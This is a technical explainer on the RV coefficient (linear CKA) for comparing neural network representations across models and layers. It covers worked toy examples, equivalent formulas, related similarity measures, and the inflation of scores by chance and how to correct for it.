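# RV coefficients for comparing representations across many AI models and layers, and what a high value shows

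## What is being compared when two networks' representations are compared?

The RV coefficient is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the similarities between items in one table of measurements match those in another table for the same items. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s, for instance to compare two tasting panels' scores for the same wines. In machine learning, the items are inputs to a neural network, such as sentences or images, and the measurements are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes them. In this field the coefficient is usually called linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA). Researchers use it to find out whether separately trained AI models arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

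### A layer's activations as a table

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number, its activation. A layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, form the activation vector for that input. A layer with 768 units turns a sentence into 768 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space.

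Stacking the vectors a layer produces for many inputs gives its representation matrix, which has one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines this matrix for any layer of any network. Statisticians call such a matrix a block when it is one of several.

Comparing two networks means comparing two of these matrices. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) state the usual condition that corresponding rows of the two matrices must belong to paired inputs, while the number of columns may differ. The paired inputs can be of different kinds, such as a caption for a language model and the matching photograph for a vision model. Two layers of a single network can be compared in the same way.

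### Why the columns do not match

Nothing justifies pairing unit 1 of one network with unit 1 of the other, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Widths often differ, and a layer of 768 units has no unit-by-unit counterpart in a layer of 4,096. Even when the widths are equal, the order of the units carries no information. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains why. If two hidden units are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, two columns of the representation matrix are swapped, but the network still computes exactly the same function.

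Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, allow much more than shuffling. A transformer carries a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) from block to block, and every block adds its own result to that vector. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate this running vector in any way at all without altering the network's output. The construction is short:

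1. Rotate the embedding weights, which produce the first vector.
2. Apply the reverse rotation to the weights through which each block reads the vector.
3. Rotate the weights through which each block writes its result back.
4. Apply the reverse rotation once more at the final output.

The only step between blocks is a normalisation that divides each vector by its length, which rotation does not change. (Some transformers use a slightly different normalisation, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to convert them first without changing their output.) The rotated network gives the same output for every input, even though each column of its activations is now a mixture of all the old columns. Inside a feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so a rotation would generally change the output, but the units can still be reordered.

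Training may not produce a rotation even if the architecture permits one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, trained from different random starting points. The rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's looked like a random rotation. Part of the evidence is its distance from no rotation at all, which is weak evidence by itself because simply reordering the units would give about the same distance. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested the units more directly. It matched each unit in one language model with the unit in another that correlated with it best, then checked the pair on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original units did better in every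 pair of models, so they are not wholly arbitrary, but a gap of 0.02 is a weak basis for comparing two networks column by column.

### Comparing relations among inputs

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) avoids having to match individual units between networks, with an approach neuroscientists already used for brains. This approach measures how similar the representations of each pair of inputs are within each network, then compares the two sets of similarities.

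A toy case with four inputs and two units per network shows the steps.

| Input | Network A, raw | Network A, centred | Network B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (8, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| dog | (8, 1) | (3, −1) | (2.6, 1.8) |
| car | (2, 3) | (−3, 1) | (−2.6, −1.8) |
| truck | (2, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

Plotted on graph paper, network A's points are the corners of a rectangle six wide and two high, with the animals on the right and the vehicles on the left. Network B's points form the same rectangle, rotated by about 53 degrees. Comparing individual units works badly here because neither of B's units has a correlation with A's second unit above 0.41 in absolute value, even though the two sets of points differ only by a rotation.

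Centring means subtracting each column's average, here 5 and 2 for network A, so that the average point is at zero. This matters because the next steps measure everything from zero. They measure similarity with the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. On A's raw numbers, the inner product of cat and truck is 19, as if the two were alike. After centring, it is −10, which fits their position at opposite corners.

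The covariance matrix describes the spread of the centred points by giving the variance of each unit and, for each pair of units, the extent to which they rise and fall together. For A the variances are 9 and 1 and the covariance is 0. For B the variances are 3.88 and 6.12 and the covariance is 3.84. These values differ only because the two clouds lie at different angles to the axes. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix don't depend on that angle. The largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, and each later one is the largest variance along any direction at right angles to the earlier ones. Both networks have eigenvalues 9 and 1, so in each, nine tenths of the variance lies along the line from vehicles to animals.

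The Gram matrix describes the same cloud in terms of inputs. It is the table of inner products between every pair of centred activation vectors:

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| dog | 8 | 10 | −10 | −8 |
| car | −8 | −10 | 10 | 8 |
| truck | −10 | −8 | 8 | 10 |

Networks A and B both have this Gram matrix. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so a third network with a thousand units would also have a four-by-four matrix for the same four inputs. Shuffling or rotating the units doesn't change its entries. The RV coefficient is the cosine between two of these matrices, each written out as one long list of numbers, and it equals 1 for A and B.

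Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a measure that ignores rotation should not also ignore stretching, even though a linear layer that comes next could undo any stretch. First, a measure that ignores every reversible linear change is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because it gives the same score to all representations of full rank (roughly, those in which no input's vector is a combination of the others'). Second, how far a representation spreads along each direction seems to be a real property of trained networks. When the researchers plotted the CIFAR-10 test images, which are small photographs, along the two directions of greatest variance, the plots looked similar for two networks with different random starting points.

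Klabunde and colleagues note that ignoring rotation makes no sense when the axes have fixed meanings, as in word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

### Which numbers go into a row

For an image classifier, the choice of row is usually obvious. A language model requires more choices because it computes a vector for every token at every layer, so a single text yields a three-way array of layers, tokens and units. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) follows the common procedure of choosing a layer, reducing each text's token vectors at that layer to one vector (pooling), and stacking the results with one row per text.

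*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three kinds of pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the final token's vector can reflect the whole text. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which dilutes anything present in only a few. Max pooling takes each unit's highest value in the text, which preserves brief, strong signals but is more sensitive to outliers. In the paper's tests, last-token pooling was best at detecting environmental content, and max pooling was best for social and governance content.

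Other studies also disagree about the best choice. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured how well groupings in the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct matched emotion labels. The score was 0.171 using the final position and 0.045 using an average over the utterance's tokens. But in the colour study, mean and max pooling behaved alike, and last-token pooling could be unstable. The prompts may explain some of this difference, because the emotion study asked the model to identify the emotion, so the final position is where the model is about to answer.

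Another option is to have the model generate text and use its activations for the generated tokens. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They compared its activations with those of a vision model given the images, using a version of CKA corrected for chance agreement. With the same models and captions, the score was 0.184 when each row was an average over the prompt tokens and 0.410 when it was an average over 128 generated tokens.

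The higher number has a drawback for comparing two language models, because each then processes its own text as well as the common prompt. The difference in text can affect the result. When Wang and colleagues fed Qwen3 continuations written by another model, OLMo3, agreement with the images rose at first and then fell as more tokens were averaged. They suspect that later tokens conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. In one continuation, OLMo3 placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario.

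The choice of layer is just as open. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that, across 32 text-embedding tasks, intermediate layers often give more useful representations than the last one. Wang and colleagues found the same for prompt tokens, but late layers did well for generated tokens, and they do not explain the discrepancy. There is no agreed rule for matching layers between two models of different depth. According to Gröger and colleagues, many studies therefore compute the score for all pairs of layers and report the highest, which has statistical consequences of its own. A coefficient "between two models" is therefore incomplete without the inputs, layers and pooling rule used to compute it.

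### Four things that "shared structure" can mean

"Shared internal structure", which readers may infer from a high RV coefficient between two networks, can mean several things. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement in geometry, in linearly accessible information and in the tuning of individual units. Networks could also agree in their computations.

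The RV coefficient directly measures only how similar the pairwise geometry of the tested inputs is in two networks, meaning whether inputs that lie close together or far apart in one network do so in the other, ignoring overall scale. A perfect match on cats, dogs, cars and trucks doesn't show where either network would place a sentence about tax law. Any conclusion about readable information, features or computation needs a further argument, and much of the coefficient's value as evidence depends on how much such arguments can establish.

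Two networks hold the same linearly readable information if weighted sums of their activations can recover the same properties of the input. This can be true even when their geometry differs. Tripling the second unit of network A turns the rectangle into a square, with cat now as far from dog as from car. Every weighted sum still works after an adjustment to one weight, yet the RV coefficient between the old and new versions is only 0.78. The opposite failure, a high coefficient despite lost information, is more worrying. Deleting the second unit from the original network instead makes cat and dog indistinguishable, but the coefficient between the full and damaged networks is still 0.99, because that unit held only a tenth of the variance.

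Sharing features is a stricter condition. A feature is a property of the input, such as grammatical number or sentiment, that a particular unit or direction tracks. Network A has a unit that only separates animals from vehicles, whereas both units of B mix that distinction with the other one. The coefficient between them is still 1 because, as de Varda and colleagues point out, measures that ignore rotation cannot, by construction, detect agreement between individual axes. Agreement between axes also does not establish what they represent, because a unit can recur across models without matching any property that a person would recognise.

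A network's computation is the sequence of steps that leads from input to output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show that this computation can be only loosely tied to the geometry of the representations in two-layer linear networks. They set the weights so that the hidden layer arranged its inputs in the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They also prove that the same hidden arrangement can support different functions. An RV coefficient of 1 at one layer therefore doesn't show how each network produced that arrangement or what its later layers do with it.

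## How is the RV coefficient computed, and how is it related to CKA?

Yves Escoufier introduced the RV coefficient in 1970 and named it in 1973. It extends correlation from two single variables to two groups of variables measured on the same items. In 1976 Robert and Escoufier showed that several standard methods, including principal component analysis and multivariate regression, amount to maximising this coefficient under different constraints.

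Machine learning researchers reached the same formula through work on kernels, which are functions that score how alike two items are. In 2001 Cristianini and colleagues proposed comparing two kernels by the cosine between their tables of scores, and in 2012 Cortes and colleagues added the centring step. Josse and Holmes (2014), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, remarked that the machine-learning work made no connection with the RV literature, although the two fields had developed very similar tests. Purdom, a statistician, had pointed out the link in 2006. Kornblith and colleagues applied centered kernel alignment (CKA) to neural networks in 2019 and noted that with the simplest kernel, the plain inner product, it equals the RV coefficient. Results about the RV coefficient therefore apply directly to CKA with this kernel, and vice versa.

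### Three ways to write the same number

Let X be the first network's representation matrix after centring, and Y the second's. Their Gram matrices are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, where ᵀ turns rows into columns. In these symbols, the cosine that defines the RV coefficient is:

RV = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j, including each input paired with itself. The numerator is large when the same pairs of inputs have large inner products in both networks, and the denominator removes the effect of their overall size.

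We can work through the formula by hand with four inputs and two units per network. The networks share one unit, a, and differ in the other.

| Input | X: unit a | X: unit b | Y: unit a | Y: unit c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every column already averages zero, and columns a, b and c are uncorrelated with one another. Both networks place the inputs at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, but they arrange them differently. Input 1 is diagonally opposite input 4 in X and input 3 in Y.

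In both Gram matrices, an input has an inner product of 2 with itself, −2 with the input at the opposite corner and 0 with its two neighbours. The four diagonal entries each contribute 2 × 2 = 4 to the numerator, for a total of 16. The −2s contribute nothing, because each falls where the other matrix has a 0. Each matrix has eight nonzero entries whose squares are 4, so each sum of squares is 32. The coefficient is therefore 16 / √(32 × 32) = 0.5.

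The second way of writing the coefficient uses units instead of inputs:

RV = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖² means the sum of a matrix's squared entries. XᵀY contains the inner product of each column of X with each column of Y. Dividing these inner products by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs, gives covariances, and the factor n − 1 cancels from the fraction.

To see why this agrees with the Gram form, take one unit x from the first network and one unit y from the second. Unit x contributes xᵢxⱼ to entry (i, j) of K, and y contributes yᵢyⱼ to the same entry of L. Multiplying these contributions and summing over all i and j gives (Σ xᵢyᵢ) × (Σ xⱼyⱼ), which is the squared inner product of the two columns. Summing over every pair of units gives the whole numerator, and pairing each network with itself gives the denominator in the same way. In the example, unit a has an inner product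 of 4 with itself and every other pairing across the networks gives 0, so the numerator is again 4² = 16.

This form, which uses XᵀY, also makes large comparisons practical. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 768 units, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, whereas XᵀY has about 590,000. When there are more units than inputs, the Gram form takes less computation.

A third route starts from distances. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

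dᵢⱼ² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Double centring subtracts the row average and the column average from each entry, then adds back the average of the whole table. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j. It leaves −2Kᵢⱼ unchanged, because the data are centred and the rows and columns of K therefore already sum to zero. When we take the cosine between two double-centred tables of squared distances, the factor −2 appears in both and cancels, so the result is the RV coefficient.

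In the example, each row of squared distances contains 0, 4, 4 and 8. The row, column and overall averages are all 4, so double centring subtracts 4 from every entry and leaves −4, 0, 0 and 4. These are −2 times the Gram entries 2, 0, 0 and −2.

### What the coefficient ignores

Adding a constant to a unit's activations has no effect, because centring removes it. Rotating the activations replaces X with XR, where R is a rotation matrix, so the new Gram matrix is XRRᵀXᵀ. Since Rᵀ reverses the rotation, RRᵀ is the identity matrix and K is unchanged. Reflecting the activations or reordering the units leaves K unchanged for the same reason. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies every entry of K by 100, which does not change the angle between K and L.

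A general linear map A turns the Gram matrix into XAAᵀXᵀ, and AAᵀ does not usually cancel. Suppose network X replaces its unit b with a + b. A later layer can recover b by subtraction, so no information is lost, yet the coefficient between the old and new versions of X is 0.80. Rescaling a single unit can even raise the coefficient between two networks. For example, doubling unit a in X but not in Y raises it from 0.50 to 0.69.

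Copying a unit also changes the coefficient, even though the copy adds no new information. If X contains unit a twice, its coefficient with Y rises to 0.63. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes how, in general, scaling and duplicating units change the weights of the axes that make up the Gram matrix. Linear CKA equals one only when the weighted geometries of two networks match up to overall scale.

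### Which directions count most

The eigenvectors of the Gram matrix make this weighting visible. Each eigenvector of K is a list with one number per input, giving the inputs' relative positions along one of the cloud's principal directions. Its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along that direction. With eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ for K, and vⱼ and μⱼ for L, Kornblith and colleagues write the coefficient as

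RV = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

The squared inner product (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is 1 when two directions order and space the inputs identically, and 0 when they are uncorrelated. The RV coefficient compares every direction in one network with every direction in the other, and weights each squared inner product by the product of the two directions' variances.

In the squares example, all the eigenvalues are 4. The direction a overlaps perfectly with itself and no other pair overlaps, so the coefficient is 4 × 4 / 32 = 0.5. When the variances are unequal, the weights become even more unequal. The rectangle of cats, dogs, cars and trucks in the previous section had variances of 9 and 1. If two networks both have that spread, a match between their leading directions has 81 times the weight of a match between their minor directions.

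Kornblith and colleagues used the same decomposition to see where the representations of two image classifiers trained from different random initializations agreed. The two Gram matrices acted similarly on the directions with the largest eigenvalues, but this shared subspace had far fewer dimensions than the layers had units. In the last layer before the output, it had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

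### What zero and one mean

The numerator is a sum of squared covariances, so it is zero only if every unit in one network is uncorrelated with every unit in the other. A value of zero therefore rules out a linear association but not other kinds. Suppose one network has a single unit with activations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on five inputs, and another has a single unit whose activations are the squares of those values. The first unit determines the second, yet their covariance is zero and so is the RV coefficient. A true value of zero implies independence only in special cases, such as when the data have a joint normal distribution.

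With few inputs, the RV coefficient may be unable to reach zero. Centred patterns over four inputs have only three independent dimensions. Each of the two squares occupies two of these dimensions, so the squares must share at least one. The lowest possible coefficient for these squares is therefore 0.5, and shuffling the rows gives two thirds on average. A coefficient of 0.5 here is not a sign of agreement, even though the squares have a unit in common.

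When each network has just one unit, the RV coefficient is the square of the ordinary correlation, as Josse and Holmes point out. An RV of 0.5 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 or -0.71.

A coefficient of one means that K is a multiple of L. The two networks then arrange the tested inputs in the same shape, so some combination of shifting, rotating, reflecting and uniform scaling would make one set of points match the other exactly. If one network is wider, its points don't vary in the extra dimensions once the two sets are aligned.

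Some pairs of networks cannot reach an RV coefficient of one, however well their principal components match. Mordant and Segers (2021), in *Measuring dependence between random vectors via optimal transport*, derive the maximum coefficient when the eigenvalues of each block are fixed. The coefficient reaches this maximum when each principal component of one block correlates perfectly with the component of the same rank in the other. This maximum is below one unless the two sets of eigenvalues are proportional. They propose an adjusted coefficient that divides the RV coefficient by this maximum.

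The adjustment is not obviously an improvement for neural networks. The coefficient of 0.78 between the rectangle and the version with its second unit tripled is the maximum possible for those variances, so the adjusted coefficient would be 1, which correctly reflects that both contain the same directions. But deleting the second unit would also give an adjusted coefficient of 1, despite the lost information. Mordant and Segers call the unadjusted coefficient's low maximum a minor deficiency, but it is useful information for a researcher who cares how strongly a network represents each direction.

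### How related measures differ

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than thirty ways to compare representations. Several of the best known are the RV coefficient with one step changed. The table shows how much that step can affect the score for three pairs: the two squares above, the rectangle and the version with its second unit tripled, and the rectangle and the version with that unit deleted.

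| Measure | Squares | Unit tripled | Unit deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RV coefficient (linear CKA) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.994 |
| Cosine of squared distances, no centring | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.996 |
| Correlation of squared distances | −0.50 | 0.59 | 0.995 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.964 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.949 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

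Neuroscientists use the same approach as CKA under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA), usually comparing tables of distances. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that RSA and CKA are largely the same method once RSA includes centring. To equal linear CKA exactly, RSA must use squared Euclidean distances, double-centre them and compare the results with a cosine. This is the distance form of the RV coefficient given above.

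Leaving out the centring inflates the score. Distances are never negative, so any two tables of distances, treated as vectors, point in broadly similar directions. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, placed at 1, −1 and 0 in one network and at 1, 1 and −2 in the other. CKA is 0 in this case, while uncentred RSA is about 1/3. According to Williams, no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentred score below 1/3.

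Many RSA studies instead take the ordinary correlation between the distances, leaving out each input's zero distance to itself. This subtracts one overall average instead of the row and column averages, and it isn't equivalent to the RV coefficient. For the two squares, it gives −0.5 while the RV coefficient gives 0.5, because pairs that are farthest apart in one network are neighbours in the other. Williams's result also doesn't cover rank correlations, which are common in RSA too. An RSA score is therefore comparable with linear CKA only if the study used the centred version.

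Replacing squared distances with plain distances before double centring gives the square of distance correlation, which statisticians introduced in 2007. This change allows the measure to detect nonlinear relationships, because given enough data, distance correlation tends to zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. Josse and Holmes note that this also holds when distances are raised to any power between 0 and 2, but at exactly 2 the measure becomes the RV coefficient and no longer has this property. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of representational similarity measures, includes distance correlation.

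Josse and Holmes also compared a test based on the RV coefficient with the distance-based test, using simulated data with two blocks of five variables. When the blocks had a weak linear association, the RV test detected it slightly more often. When each variable in the second block was the logarithm of the square of one in the first, the distance-based test did better. They suggest running both, because a relationship that only the distance-based test detects is probably nonlinear.

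Kernel CKA keeps the cosine and the centring but uses a kernel to compute the entries of the Gram matrix. Distance correlation also belongs to the CKA family. In *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) proved that its numerator is the same as CKA's, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, when the kernel is built from distances.

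The most common alternative to the inner product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), which falls towards zero as the distance d between two inputs grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. When the bandwidth is small, the kernel is close to zero for all distant pairs, so only near neighbours matter. When the bandwidth is much larger than the distances, the kernel is approximately 1 − d²/2σ². Double centring removes the 1 and leaves only the squared-distance term, so CKA is approximately equal to the RV coefficient.

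Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels usually gave similar CKA results. In one test, they used ten copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting points, and checked whether each layer in one copy was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. RBF CKA was equally accurate with a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance between inputs, but its accuracy dropped to 80.6% with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median.

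**Procrustes similarity** measures how well two clouds of points fit after one is rotated as close as possible to the other. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) shows that this measure and the RV coefficient, which compares Gram matrices, both use the singular values of XᵀY. These values measure the strength of the association along successive pairs of matched directions. Procrustes similarity adds them up, while the RV coefficient adds up their squares, and each divides the sum by its own measure of overall size.

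Squaring gives strong associations more weight than weak ones, so the RV coefficient is less sensitive than Procrustes similarity to changes in minor directions. When the rectangle loses its second unit, the RV coefficient falls by 0.006 from a perfect score, while Procrustes similarity falls by 0.051. Harvey and colleagues also derive limits on how far apart the two measures can be, but these limits depend on the number of dimensions in each representation and are very loose for wide layers. In their simulations with random matrices, the scores could differ by a factor of two or three. A threshold for a "high" score on one measure therefore can't be converted into a fixed threshold on the other.

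**Canonical correlation analysis** (CCA) finds a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common summary score is the average of the squared correlations. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for layers of equal width, this score is the RV coefficient after whitening, which rescales every principal direction to the same variance. For unequal widths, there is an additional constant factor. In the eigenvector form, whitening makes all the weights λᵢμⱼ equal, so CCA gives the stretched rectangle a perfect score. The score also stays perfect when the unit is deleted, because the average covers only as many correlations as the narrower network has units.

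Weighting directions by variance helped linear CKA greatly in the layer-matching test on image classifiers, where CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time and this CCA score only 10.6%. The weighting was often a handicap when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Depending on where in each layer they took the activations, linear CKA was right between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, and CCA between 87.8% and 95.3%.

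Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give another account of the difference, based on what a linear readout could recover from each network. Their construction has four steps:

1. Choose a target, which is a list with one number for each input.
2. In each network, find the weighted sum of units that best tracks the target, subject to a penalty on large weights.
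3. Take the inner product of the two networks' outputs.
4. Average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated from one input to the next, and normalise so that identical networks score 1.

The result is linear CKA, because with this penalty a network's output for a target z is proportional to Kz. The inner product in step 3 is therefore proportional to zᵀKLz, and averaging over random targets leaves the numerator of the RV coefficient. A penalty on large weights discourages reading out directions with little variance, because small activations need large weights to produce a sizeable output. Penalising large outputs instead removes that disadvantage and gives CCA.

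For the two squares, both networks reproduce the target a equally well. When the target is b, X reproduces it and Y outputs zero, and the reverse holds for c. The score of 0.5 averages over complete agreement on one target and none on the other two. The average covers arbitrary targets, most of which correspond to no task anyone would set, so two networks with a high coefficient can still differ on the property a researcher wants to read out.

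## What value appears when two networks share nothing, and how can it be corrected?

Two networks that share nothing usually have an RV coefficient above zero, and it can be close to 1. To measure the score expected by chance, researchers shuffle the rows of one representation matrix, so that one network's vector for a sentence about cats might be paired with the other network's vector for a sentence about tax. Shuffling destroys the correspondence between the networks without changing the geometry within each one. The average coefficient over all possible shuffles is the null value.

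For the two squares compared earlier, the null value is 0.67, which is above their actual coefficient of 0.5. Of the 24 ways to order four rows, eight put the same inputs at opposite corners in both squares and give a coefficient of 1, and the other sixteen give 0.5.

### Calculating the null value

Finding the average doesn't require any actual shuffling. Josse and Holmes give an exact formula, which Kazi-Aoual and colleagues derived in 1995:

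null value = √(βₓ × βᵧ) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and βₓ and βᵧ are the effective dimensions of the two blocks. A block's effective dimension is

β = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one line, and it equals the number of directions when they all have the same variance. Each square has two equal eigenvalues and an effective dimension of 2, so the null value is 2/3. The rectangle with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has an effective dimension of 100/82, or 1.22, and two unrelated rectangles would score 0.41 on average.

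The formula follows from how shuffling a Gram matrix affects the coefficient. Only the numerator, Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, changes. T denotes the sum of a Gram matrix's diagonal entries.

1. Averaged over all shuffles, L has the same value in every diagonal position, Tₗ/n.
2. Each row of a centred Gram matrix sums to zero, so each of the n − 1 other entries in the row averages −Tₗ/(n(n − 1)).
3. Multiplying by K, the diagonal contributes TₖTₗ/n. The off-diagonal entries of K sum to −Tₖ, so they contribute TₖTₗ/(n(n − 1)).
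4. The two contributions add up to TₖTₗ/(n − 1). Dividing by the coefficient's usual denominator turns Tₖ into √βₓ and Tₗ into √βᵧ.

The null value therefore rises with effective dimension and falls as the number of inputs grows.

How high it can go is easiest to see with pure noise. Suppose each of two layers has d units whose activations are independent noise with variance 1. The eigenvalues of each covariance matrix then sum to about d. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix, and the d variances contribute about d to that sum. The covariance between two unrelated units is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are about d² such entries, so together they add d²/(n − 1). Putting these sums into the formula gives

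null value ≈ d / (d + n − 1)

With 4,096 units in each layer and 1,024 inputs, the null value, which is the RV coefficient expected when two layers share nothing, is 4,096/5,119, or 0.80. Two layers of pure noise would therefore look very similar. Lowering the null value to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

When the layers have different widths, the null value is approximately the square root of the product of their two fractions. Josse and Holmes simulated 43 samples with 68 variables in one block and 356 in the other, all independent. The approximation predicts an RV coefficient of 0.74 for these sizes, and the median over 1,000 simulations was 0.740.

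### Why counting units is not enough

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If one direction holds half the variance of a 4,096-unit layer and the rest is spread evenly, the effective dimension is about 4. Two unrelated layers like this would score about 0.004 on 1,024 inputs, compared with 0.80 for noise of the same width with equal variance in every direction. Duplicating every unit would double the width without changing the effective dimension or the null value.

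Josse and Holmes also analysed 43 brain tumours, using 356 measurements of gene activity and 76 of gains and losses in DNA. For noise with the same numbers of variables, the null value would be about 0.76. The exact formula gives 0.16 for the tumour data because the variables are strongly correlated with one another, so the geometric mean of the two effective dimensions is only about 7. The observed coefficient of 0.34 is about twice this null value, though it would have been unimpressive against 0.76.

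Effective dimension also helps to explain why correctly paired and shuffled data can get similar CKA scores in brain research. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared image classifiers with brain scans of people viewing the same 720 images. With ordinary CKA, the correctly paired data scored only slightly higher than shuffled data, and the two scores were the same for recordings of the brain's magnetic field.

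Murphy and colleagues found that random numbers of the same shape scored differently from shuffled brain data, even when they matched the mean and spread of each measured location. They suggest that ordinary CKA partly responds to a general pattern in brain data, such as a typical response to viewing images. A simpler explanation follows from the null formula. Their random numbers were independent across locations, whereas real locations are correlated, which lowers the effective dimension. Shuffling the rows preserves those correlations, which are the only part of the pattern that affects the average shuffled score.

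Noise spreads variance over more directions, so it can raise a score for the same reason. In the comparison of language and vision models described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to the language model's activations raised ordinary CKA. A debiased version of CKA did not show this increase.

### Inflation when the networks do share something

Chance similarity persists even when two layers are truly related. Gröger and colleagues prove this with two layers in which each unit mixes a shared signal with its own noise. With unlimited inputs, the coefficient is ρ², where ρ is the share of each unit's variance that comes from the shared signal. If the number of inputs is fixed, the measured coefficient approaches 1 as the layers grow wider, whatever the value of ρ.

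In a very wide noisy layer, all the inputs are at nearly the same distance from the centre and from one another. The Gram matrices of two such layers therefore approach the same uninformative pattern, and the cosine between them approaches 1, even if the networks share nothing.

Under the approximation above, the measured score for this construction is about the null value plus (1 − null value) × ρ². The table applies this formula to 1,024 inputs.

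| Units per layer | Score if unrelated | Score if the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

At the greatest width, a real relationship raises the score by only 0.05. A researcher comparing models of different sizes could easily mistake the increasing values in the last column for growing agreement.

Gröger and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks. They compared image models of different widths within each of two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, using the same 1,024 images. The score a pair had to exceed to beat chance rose with the pair's combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

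A real relationship can coincide with a lower score. In a second version of their simulation, Josse and Holmes replaced three of the 68 variables in the first block with noisy, doubled copies of three variables in the second. The median coefficient fell from 0.740 to 0.715 because doubling gave those three variables more variance than the rest, which lowered the effective dimension and therefore the null value. The relationship was still detectable, with a median p-value of 0.046. The p-value estimates how often shuffled data would score at least as high. Subtracting the null value left 0.014.

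### The same bias in studies of animal shape

Biologists ran into this problem before most machine learning researchers did. They use the RV coefficient to test whether two parts of an animal, such as the front and back of a jaw, vary together or independently. Each specimen is a row, and the columns are coordinates of points on its body. A low coefficient suggests the parts are separate modules.

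Museums hold many specimens of some species and few of others, which makes RV coefficients hard to compare between species. If two unrelated parts each had ten uncorrelated measurements, the expected coefficient would be 0.34 with 20 specimens and 0.09 with 100. The species with fewer specimens would appear to have more tightly connected parts.

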